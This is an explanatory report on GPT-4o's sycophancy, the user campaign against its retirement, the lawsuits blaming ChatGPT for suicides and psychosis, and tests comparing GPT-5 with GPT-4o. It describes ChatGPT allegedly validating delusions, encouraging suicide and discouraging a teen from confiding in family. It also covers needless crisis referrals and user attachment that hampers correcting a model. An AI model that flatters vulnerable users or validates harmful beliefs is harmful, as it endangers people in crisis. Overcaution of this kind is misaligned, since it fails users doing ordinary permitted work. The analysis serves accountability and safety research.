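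*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared Reddit posts from before and after the update. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts stayed higher than before for almost a month. On 24 March, seven weeks after the update, Replika let people who had signed up before February go back to the old version.

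De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to rate, out of 100, how much they would mourn various things if they ceased to exist. Replika scored 64, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75. Replika's chief executive helped recruit the participants through the company's official channels, so they were probably keener on Replika than most users.

OpenAI and Replika's maker both made an abrupt change and then restored the old version for some existing customers. But Replika's users were defending a feature the company had removed because of a regulator's order, so theirs is a clearer case of customers resisting a safety measure. OpenAI was under no such order, and the GPT-5 launch also removed models that nobody had called unsafe.

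Soulmate, another companion app, shut down with a week's notice, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Jaime Banks, a professor who studies relationships with AI, surveyed dozens of users before and after the closure. A few were merely disappointed and others were deeply distraught, according to Syracuse University, where Banks works. Lai writes that Banks found that users who thought of the companion as portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who saw it as part of the app grieved for it as if it had died.

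Soulmate's users had little to gain from a campaign because the whole service was closing. Complaining was more promising for GPT-4o's users, whatever they thought about moving a companion. OpenAI was still running the model for developers and in ChatGPT's voice mode, so it could easily reverse its decision, and it had paying customers to lose.

### The dispute over stigma

Many campaigners said GPT-4o had helped them. One user in Lai's sample credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression, and another said it brought comfort and calm in low moments. Nobody has checked these self-reports, but research on other chatbots lends them some support. De Freitas and colleagues cite studies in which Replika users reported less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts, and an experiment in which AI companions reduced loneliness.

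Campaigners also objected to being called addicted or delusional, and to having their posts dismissed as spam from fake accounts. Wu counted 3,563 posts making these complaints under the category of stigma. Remarks by OpenAI staff added to the resentment. In November 2025 Roon wrote on X that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon", and later deleted the post.

The charge of delusion seems wrong for most of these people. Banks told Scientific American that the Soulmate users understood the chatbot was not a real person but said their feelings about the connection were real. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, an article on mental health apps, suggests that distress may be an expected response when a company suddenly withdraws a source of support, and that it can also be a consumer-protection issue. It reserves the word "delusional" for rare,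 high-risk cases.

The charge of addiction is harder to settle. In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of people whose companions had changed or disappeared, and concluded that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on a chatbot as a clinical disorder. But some users describe their own behaviour as addiction. One person quoted by Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept feeding archived conversations into a chatbot to bring a companion back, knowing it would fail again, and called this a "cyclical sequence of pain".

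Critics can worry about users' attachment without believing that anyone is deluded. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how GPT models respond to users in distress, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. On this view, training rewards a model for pleasing people, who become attached to it and fight to keep it when the company tries to correct it, which helps preserve the fault. Naito similarly argues that attachment makes later safety changes harder, both commercially and politically, so companies have to act before it spreads. OpenAI's reversal about a day after the launch is consistent with this.

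A protest alone doesn't show that users' attachment to GPT-4o was harmful, because people also fight to keep things that are good for them. A patient might campaign to keep a therapist's clinic open, for example, and that wouldn't be evidence against the therapist. Critics need separate evidence that GPT-4o was bad for the people who loved it.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* also suggests interpreting the protest as grief over a lost attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". That is too simple, since 28 percent of the posts that gave reasons said the replacement was inadequate and 29 percent appealed to rights. But Wu points out that the reasons people give in public may not be their motives. Someone who misses a companion may find it easier to write about consumer rights.

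One user in the companion forums studied by Poonsiriwong and colleagues said a chatbot had helped them realise they were transgender and given them the confidence to come out. They then chose to end the relationship with it to live more fully offline. In general, people who ended things themselves seemed to reach closure more easily, while those who thought the loss was reversible often kept trying to undo it. OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o may therefore have made it harder for some users to let go, since it showed them that a lost model could come back, though nobody has tested this.

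Ridicule probably makes matters worse whichever side is right. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues describe the grief of people who lose an AI companion as disenfranchised, meaning society does not accept it as a real loss, and link this to isolation and greater distress. Banks warned Syracuse University's readers that such people may grieve deeply without support. If critics fear that users rely on a chatbot instead of people, mocking those users gives them another reason not to confide in other people.

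## Reported harms and the lawsuits over GPT-4o

Most of the evidence that GPT-4o harmed people attached to it has come from journalists and from lawyers suing OpenAI. In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the *New York Times* had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

In one of the newspaper's examples, ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality. In another, it told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

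The count shows that such crises happened and that ChatGPT was involved in them, but not how common they were, because reporters hear of a case only when someone tells them. OpenAI already faced five wrongful-death suits when the article appeared, so its count of three deaths cannot have included everyone whose family blamed the chatbot. OpenAI had no better figure for that spring because it was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of distress. It later estimated that hundreds of thousands of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure includes symptoms from any cause.

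The count also can't show that ChatGPT caused the crises. Mental health professionals told the *Times* that 5 to 15 percent of people may be prone to delusional thinking. Even 5 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would be 40 million people, and some of them would have had a crisis in 2025 without a chatbot. Transcripts are better evidence because they show what ChatGPT wrote at each point, but they can't show what the person would have done without it.

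### Raine v. OpenAI

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI and Altman over their son's suicide. Adam signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. According to the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, ChatGPT presented itself as the only confidant who understood him. The family alleges that ChatGPT was discussing methods of suicide with him by January 2025 and helping him plan by April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family.

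According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system also flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The second number is weaker evidence than it seems, because a message recommending a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. The flags may matter more, since the family argues that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were and let them continue because the company put engagement and session length ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025).

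Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so that update played no part in his death. The previous version, released on 27 March, cannot explain what the family says happened in January. If the allegations are true, the danger already existed in versions of GPT-4o that had caused no public outcry, and returning to one of them would not have removed it.

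### The suits that followed

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits. The two groups had brought the first wrongful-death case against an AI company, Character.AI, a year earlier. Four of the new suits concern people who died by suicide: Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter, sued on their own behalf.

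The Shamblin complaint blames ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o for the mental illness and death of a 23-year-old, according to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), an analysis by the law firm McGuireWoods. On the morning he died, Shamblin told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life, and it allegedly answered with an approving farewell. If it did, it dangerously validated a decision that a friend would have tried to stop.

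Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. In December her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Adams had not been talking to ChatGPT herself, but the suit alleges that the chatbot validated her son's paranoid delusions about her, as Fortune (2025) reported. Soelberg's own estate brought a separate suit in federal court, alleging that GPT-4o, the version he used, told him that he was not crazy and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him.

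In a May 2026 lawsuit, a family claimed that GPT-4o had made personalised drug suggestions to a man who later died of an overdose (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). In a July suit, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*).

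By October 2026, some of the claims involved conversations held after GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced suits for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, and for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. The Habib family alleges that the chatbot, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. The conversations about suicide took place in late March and April 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

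Another October suit, summarised in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, concerns a schedule for reducing a woman's epilepsy medication. It alleges bad medical advice, and flattery may have played no part. The more such cases succeed, the harder it will be to treat GPT-4o's sycophancy as the only cause of the harms people attribute to ChatGPT.

### What the plaintiffs have to prove

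In their request to combine the cases, attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the lawyers describe a shared allegation that OpenAI sold a badly designed product without reasonable safety testing and did not warn customers of the risks.

The alleged design defect has five parts: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and availability at any hour. Because sycophancy is only one of these, a jury could find for a family without deciding how much harm it did.

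Under strict product liability, plaintiffs have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. The Raines argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to the law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). California courts also recognise a test under which a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits.

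That second test would bring the argument over GPT-4o's warmth into court. Plaintiffs could cite GPT-5 as evidence that OpenAI could have built a less flattering model, since the company put GPT-5's rate of sycophantic replies at less than half of GPT-4o's. OpenAI could answer that many users valued GPT-4o's manner and said it had helped them, and that the company could not necessarily have done in May 2024 what it could do in August 2025.

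A claim of failure to warn depends on what the company knew or should have known, and the plaintiffs have some evidence from inside OpenAI. Gretchen Krueger, who worked there on policy research, tested its technology around 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Krueger told the *Times* that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked staff to investigate. Meanwhile, OpenAI's website carried a small notice that ChatGPT "can make mistakes", which did not mention that it might feed a delusion.

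The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune that the case would test whether OpenAI had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market", a claim about the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The best-documented instance of OpenAI overriding its own testers is the release of HH, almost a year later. That release may help the plaintiffs persuade a jury that the company habitually put speed first, but it is not evidence of what OpenAI tested or skipped before launching GPT-4o.

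### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI has conceded some of the facts behind these suits and disputes the conclusions that the plaintiffs draw from them:

| Question | Plaintiffs | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Was GPT-4o sycophantic? | Yes, in a way that fostered dependence | Altman admitted that the spring 2025 updates were |
| Did the safeguards weaken in long conversations? | Yes | Admitted that they could "degrade" |
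| Did the company know that users were becoming attached? | Yes | Altman wrote in August 2025 that it had tracked this for about a year |
| Did ChatGPT cause Adam Raine's death? | Yes | Denies it |
| Is ChatGPT a product? | Yes | Says it is a service |

The legal rules depend on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, the families cannot rely on strict liability and must prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Moneywise reports that the judge in the Character.AI case treated the chatbot as a product, but that ruling does not bind the California court. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, it is unclear whether strict liability covers chatbots.

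OpenAI answered the Raine complaint on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said that a full reading of his chats showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's summary of the filing, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

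OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which forbid asking for advice about self-harm, and that he had disguised his intentions to get past the safeguards. In a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025), Edelson called it disturbing that OpenAI would blame Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

The 100 referrals do not contradict the family's account, because ChatGPT could have recommended a hotline 100 times and still have made things worse in other messages. His earlier suicidal thoughts are a bigger problem for the plaintiffs, because they make other causes plausible. But they do not rule out that ChatGPT contributed, and Altman had written that OpenAI did not want the chatbot to reinforce the beliefs of fragile users. The court will also have to work out which harmful answers ChatGPT gave after being misled about the user's intentions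 and which came from safeguards that had weakened on their own.

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context, and that the company had given the court the full transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. In February 2026 it asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts had come out in court.

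### Where the cases stand

On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, combined twelve suits, including Raine and the seven from November, into one proceeding called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported combining them, but the Raines and the Adams estate opposed it, perhaps because it paused their cases until a new judge took over.

That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits. The increase is a poor measure of harm because Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen suits before October, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court months earlier that more were coming.

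None of the 33 lawsuits had reached trial, and the court had not decided whether ChatGPT is a product. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described families who did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

In the separate federal suit, OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to pause or dismiss the Soelberg estate's claims because the Adams case covered the same events. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He reasoned that GPT-4o might have encouraged delusions in a way that led to one death and not the other, and that OpenAI might have known about the risk of self-harm but not the risk of violence. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

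### The state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately, in coordinated complaints that share long passages. Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

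Unlike the families, a state that accuses a company of misleading the public can focus on what the company said and knew, and may not have to prove that a chatbot caused any one death. The states could therefore win where a family fails to prove causation, but their victory might settle little about whether GPT-4o's flattery made anyone ill.

### Harm to a few people

Average ratings can rise while a few users come to serious harm, and those users can be too few to put pressure on the company by leaving. Suppose a change in tone contributed to a crisis for one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. If all 800 of them left, the weekly total would fall by 0.0001 percent.

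Cancellations and complaints miss some of the people a chatbot harms, including users who have died and users who still believe what it told them. They can also miss people other than the user. Suzanne Adams's son's conversations with the chatbot could endanger her whether or not she was a customer. A court can examine what happened to one such person and make the company pay if it was at fault.

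Courts can also demand records. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, fearing that her former partner would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep it blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs within about a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. In the coordinated cases, similar orders could require OpenAI to produce internal documents, such as records of how much weight it gave users' approval in training GPT-4o.

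The lawsuits are slow and give a partial picture of GPT-4o's effects. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT ten days after the order combining the cases, so any verdict on its design will come too late to protect its users and can only influence later models. Because the lawsuits center on people who were hurt, they also leave out users who say GPT-4o helped them through a bad year. If a jury weighs the model's risks against its benefits, OpenAI will have a reason to call some of those users as witnesses.

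## Was GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o? The measurements

The families suing OpenAI can cite GPT-5 as a design that flatters users less, but that argument depends on GPT-5 being safer. In most tests, GPT-5 flattered people less than GPT-4o and handled mental health crises better. Some researchers found no difference, and one campaign group found that GPT-5 gave harmful answers more often.

The name "GPT-5" also covers several models. A quick model, which OpenAI calls gpt-5-main or GPT-5 Instant, replaced GPT-4o for most uses in ChatGPT. A slower reasoning model handles harder questions, and ChatGPT switches to smaller "mini" versions when a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI changed the quick model on 15 August 2025 and again on 3 October, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

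### OpenAI's sycophancy scores

OpenAI measured sycophancy in two ways before the launch. In the offline test, it ran each model on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and were likely to provoke a bad answer, then scored the answers for sycophancy (lower is better). According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's quick model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040.

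For the other measurement, OpenAI gave the quick version of GPT-5 to some users in early A/B tests and checked a random sample of its replies. Sycophancy was 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. This is better evidence of what ordinary users experienced, because nobody had picked the messages to provoke flattery. But OpenAI gave neither the sample size nor the starting rate, so the 75 percent reduction could mean a drop from 40 percent of replies to 10 percent, or from 4 percent to 1 percent.

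OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on sycophancy scores. If the test results came from the same kind of scoring, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid flattery the grader detects while keeping subtler kinds. Ratings by people outside the company are therefore a useful check.

These results describe GPT-5 around its launch. Within days, OpenAI made it warmer, adding touches such as "Good question", and announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The announcement gave no figures. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer quoted the announcement and complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in replies where it hadn't before.

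### Sensitive conversations

GPT-5's launch tests did not cover emotional reliance or users with delusions. OpenAI published its first results on those in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, after more than 170 clinicians had helped it improve the quick model. Its main claim was that the 3 October update had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80 percent. That figure compares the updated GPT-5 with the 15 August version, not with GPT-4o.

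The comparison with GPT-4o comes from psychiatrists and psychologists who rated about 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. The table gives their results beside OpenAI's automated scores, which are the share of replies that met the company's own standard.

| Kind of conversation | Share of users in a given week | Undesired replies from October's GPT-5, compared with GPT-4o | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, October GPT-5 |
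|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% fewer (677 replies rated) | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 52% fewer (630) | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% fewer (507) | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are OpenAI's best evidence that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, but the improvement is moderate. In the conversations about psychosis and mania, the new model gave about six undesired replies for every ten from GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. The clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

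The automated scores show a much larger change, but they probably overstate the progress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built these tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Almost any later model will look better on a test made from an earlier model's failures, because the later model will fail on different cases. Two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had when it released the August version show smaller gains, from 87 to 93 percent and from 81 to 89 percent.

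Even so, the August scores are awkward for OpenAI because the version of GPT-5 that had just replaced GPT-4o often failed the company's own standard with users who might be psychotic. Without a GPT-4o score on the same test, they don't show whether that version was better or worse than GPT-4o.

### Seven people in ten thousand

OpenAI's estimates imply that about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. About 1.2 million have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about as many show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, and the estimates include symptoms from any cause.

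OpenAI's figures are also uncertain. The company warns that it has to accept some false alarms to find most of the real cases, and that small differences in method can change the numbers a lot. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of hospital records, reports a prevalence of 0.013 percent for "AI psychosis" and treats this as consistent with OpenAI's figures. The agreement means little, because the study counted patients with a psychosis diagnosis whose records linked worse symptoms to a chatbot, while OpenAI counted users whose messages suggested symptoms.

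The estimates show why an A/B test cannot detect this kind of harm. Suppose OpenAI gives a new version to 10,000 users for a week while another 10,000 keep the old one. At 0.07 percent, about seven people in each group will show signs of psychosis or mania.

Suppose 60 percent of users are satisfied with the old version, and the new one turns all seven of these people from satisfied to dissatisfied. Satisfaction falls to 59.93 percent, a drop of 0.07 percentage points. Chance alone would typically produce a difference about ten times as large, 0.7 points, between two groups of this size.

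Studying only the seven affected people would not help much. If the old version responded badly to 40 percent of such people and the new one to 20 percent, there would be about three bad cases in one group and one or two in the other. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement, OpenAI would need about 80 affected people in each group, or roughly 114,000 users. It would also have to look for the affected people, which it was not doing in April 2025.

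This is a good reason to test models on difficult conversations chosen in advance, as OpenAI did in October. But whoever chooses the conversations strongly influences the result, so it matters whether outsiders who chose their own reached the same conclusion.

### Tests by outsiders

In October 2025 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford University to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. It also gave advice suited to specific conditions, such as depression or eating disorders, rather than only recommending a crisis hotline. But it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

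The organisation's published assessments are harsher, and they do not score GPT-4o. Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers on 23 October, while crediting it with meaningful progress. Three weeks later, its *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) covered GPT-5 and three rival chatbots across 13 conditions and rated all four chatbots unacceptable for that use. This does not contradict Vasan, because a model can be better than its predecessor and still be a poor source of help for a 14-year-old with an eating disorder.

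MIT researchers used chatbots to play people in crisis, basing the roles on 18 publicly reported cases, according to *The chatbot delusion crisis*. Their study is probably *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), whose cases include users of Meta AI and Character.AI as well as ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 did significantly better than GPT-4o but still faltered when a user described feeling addicted to a chatbot, which is close to the problem that worried GPT-4o's critics most. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no figures for this test or for the Stanford one.

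Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran a smaller test but published far more detail. The AI model Kimi K2 played a user who was drawn to conspiracy theories, showed signs of mania, or believed they had made a great discovery. Research assistants at Princeton pasted its messages into ChatGPT and pasted the replies back, for 20 turns. Two of them graded every reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back, and four bad ones, such as treating a delusion as true. The team ran 14 conversations with each model in ChatGPT and 14 with each through the API.

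In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5. In a conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, and then a fake official denial. Both models recommended outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly early in the conversation, while GPT-5 did so increasingly towards the end, when the simulated user was deeper in trouble.

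GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o mainly by doing less to make things worse. It pushed back only a little more and still averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per turn.

The same study gives reason for caution about nearly every other test in this field. Researchers usually test models through the API because they can automate it, but GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly there as in ChatGPT. An August test using the same prompts had found about ten times as much bad behaviour as good from GPT-5 through the API. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated it in early October, the proportions had reversed. OpenAI's update of 3 October may explain this, but a result that can reverse in two months is weak evidence about the model someone is using today.

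Their own comparison was also limited by its small sample of fourteen conversations per model, and the two graders' scores for individual behaviours were only moderately correlated, at 0.41. The researchers used temporary chats, which have no memory, so they could not test a feature that many attached users valued. OpenAI had also begun passing some sensitive messages to other models that autumn. If that happened in these tests, GPT-4o's results in ChatGPT may look better than they would have if GPT-4o had answered every message.

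### Tests that GPT-5 did not win

A Columbia University team gave ChatGPT prompts with psychotic content and comparison prompts without it, then rated how appropriate the replies were. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, they found no statistical difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, both of which were much more likely to reply inappropriately to the psychotic prompts. For the free version of ChatGPT, the odds of a worse rating were almost 26 times as high on psychotic prompts as on the others.

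The test may have shown no difference only because it was too small to detect a moderate one. The result for the free version still matters, because free users were the ones who had to stay on GPT-5 after August. OpenAI had moved them to a less flattering model, but that didn't guarantee them good answers when they were ill.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 gave harmful replies more often than GPT-4o. The group gave both models prompts about subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and judged 63 of GPT-5's 120 replies harmful (53 percent), against 52 of GPT-4o's 120 (43 percent), according to Futurism. GPT-5 listed six methods of self-harm where GPT-4o told the user to get help. GPT-5 also agreed to write a fictional suicide note, which GPT-4o had refused to do.

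If the replies are independent, a gap of that size would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time, so the test does not show that GPT-5 was worse overall. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect its early October improvements. The examples are still troubling because they suggest a particular cause.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to use "safe completions". Earlier models mostly either answered a request or refused it, depending on whether it seemed acceptable. GPT-5 is supposed to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules, even when the user's intention is unclear. OpenAI reported that this made its models safer and more helpful. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) reports that the campaign group thought it worked less well than refusing.

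In the system card's tests on difficult conversations, the quick version of GPT-5 did significantly better than GPT-4o with requests for help with crime, but significantly worse with threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity. Reducing flattery did not improve every kind of safety, and there is no reason to expect that it would.

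### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

The #Keep4o campaigners complained instead that GPT-4o's successors were cold. In March 2026 Michael and Anastasia Keeman of Keido Labs, a British company, published the first attempt to measure this, *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten turns each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, and a lonely retiree growing dependent on the chatbot. The Keemans ran each conversation five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, producing 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. An AI judge scored the replies from 1 to 10.

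| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Empathy differed little between the models, and the differences were not statistically significant. Crisis detection improved, most of all in a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average fell to 3.6 on the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini never dropped below 7.8. GPT-4o missed the crisis in two of the five runs.

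GPT-5-mini gave less safe advice than GPT-4o. When a user with panic attacks asked what to do, GPT-4o scored 9.68 and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64, because the newer model gave advice that the judge thought should come from a professional. GPT-4o was better at avoiding such advice, and it kept identifying itself as an AI when a user tried to manipulate it.

The finding on crisis detection agrees with the other tests. The finding on empathy is much weaker as an answer to the campaigners, for several reasons:

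- GPT-5-mini was not the main successor to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's system card, the mini version takes over after a user reaches a limit.
- The Keemans used the API and gave every model the same instruction to be "warm, helpful, and honest" about its limitations. If GPT-5 was colder mainly by default, that instruction may have removed the difference.
- The judge is a product of Michael Keeman's own company, and nobody had compared its scores with those of human clinicians.

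The average scores were also close to the top of the scale, so no model could score much higher than another. The users' complaint was partly about length and tone, which differ from recognising a person's feelings.

The Keemans suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's best moments because its replies varied more in quality. They did not test this, and their data cast some doubt on it. The empathy scores of o4-mini varied even more, but nobody campaigned to save it. They reply that few people used that model for conversation, which is plausible.

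### Needless caution

Users who missed GPT-4o also complained that newer models refused reasonable requests or offered a hotline number to someone who was only having a bad day. Safety tests tend not to measure this problem. OpenAI's addendum reports the share of replies that did not break its rules, and a model that answered every message with a hotline number would probably score very well on that measure.

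The evidence on outright refusals goes against the users' complaint. GPT-5 was more willing than GPT-4o to engage with dangerous requests in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test, and GPT-5-mini was more willing to give advice in the Keemans' test. OpenAI designed safe completions to reduce flat refusals. But both tests used prompts about serious subjects, and the users were objecting to how ChatGPT treated harmless ones.

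The clearest measurement of unnecessary caution came later and has no GPT-4o figure for comparison. In 2026, Common Sense Media's testers sent ChatGPT 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which called for crisis help according to the organization's clinical experts. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of them. The testers thought this was dangerous as well as irritating, because a teenager who constantly gets such referrals may stop reading them.

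OpenAI's prevalence estimates show why some needless caution is hard to avoid. Among 10,000 users, about 15 have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If ChatGPT recognised all 15 but mistook one in 100 of the others for a person at risk, it would raise about 100 false alarms, nearly seven for every correct one. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but ChatGPT would then miss some of the 15.

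### ChatGPT in 2026

Later OpenAI models did better on some of these tests. The hospital-records study cites simulations in which GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusional belief, while GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations. *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, May 2026) reported on a benchmark by the company Mpathic, for which 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role-plays about suicide. The six models tested, including GPT-5.2, generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous signs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness.

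Models also continued to agree with mistaken users. In Naveed and Fain's experiments, GPT-5.4-mini often gave up correct answers when challenged, although it resisted much better when told to put accuracy first.

The most extensive outside test of ChatGPT in the second half of 2026 is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts between July and late September, about half of them before 18 August, when OpenAI launched protections for teenagers and promised that ChatGPT would behave less like a friend. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

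Much of what ChatGPT wrote about mental health was sound. It refused to give a 13-year-old with signs of an eating disorder a minimum calorie target, and repeatedly told her to talk to her mother and see a pediatrician. But after the launch it named a crisis hotline in 23 percent of its replies to 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged in advance to need a referral, down from 33 percent before. It suggested talking to a trusted adult in 94 percent of replies, up from 87 percent.

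ChatGPT's responses to teenagers had barely changed. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged the concern and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me," the same sentence it had written before the launch. The reply reassures a young person about a habit their friends have good reason to question.

These results do not provide a sycophancy rate that can be compared with GPT-5's 0.052. The testers used teenagers' accounts and had no GPT-4o results for comparison, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing.

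The testers also encountered OpenAI's preference testing. While one of them was playing a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices, ChatGPT told the user they were giving feedback on a new version and asked which of two responses they preferred.

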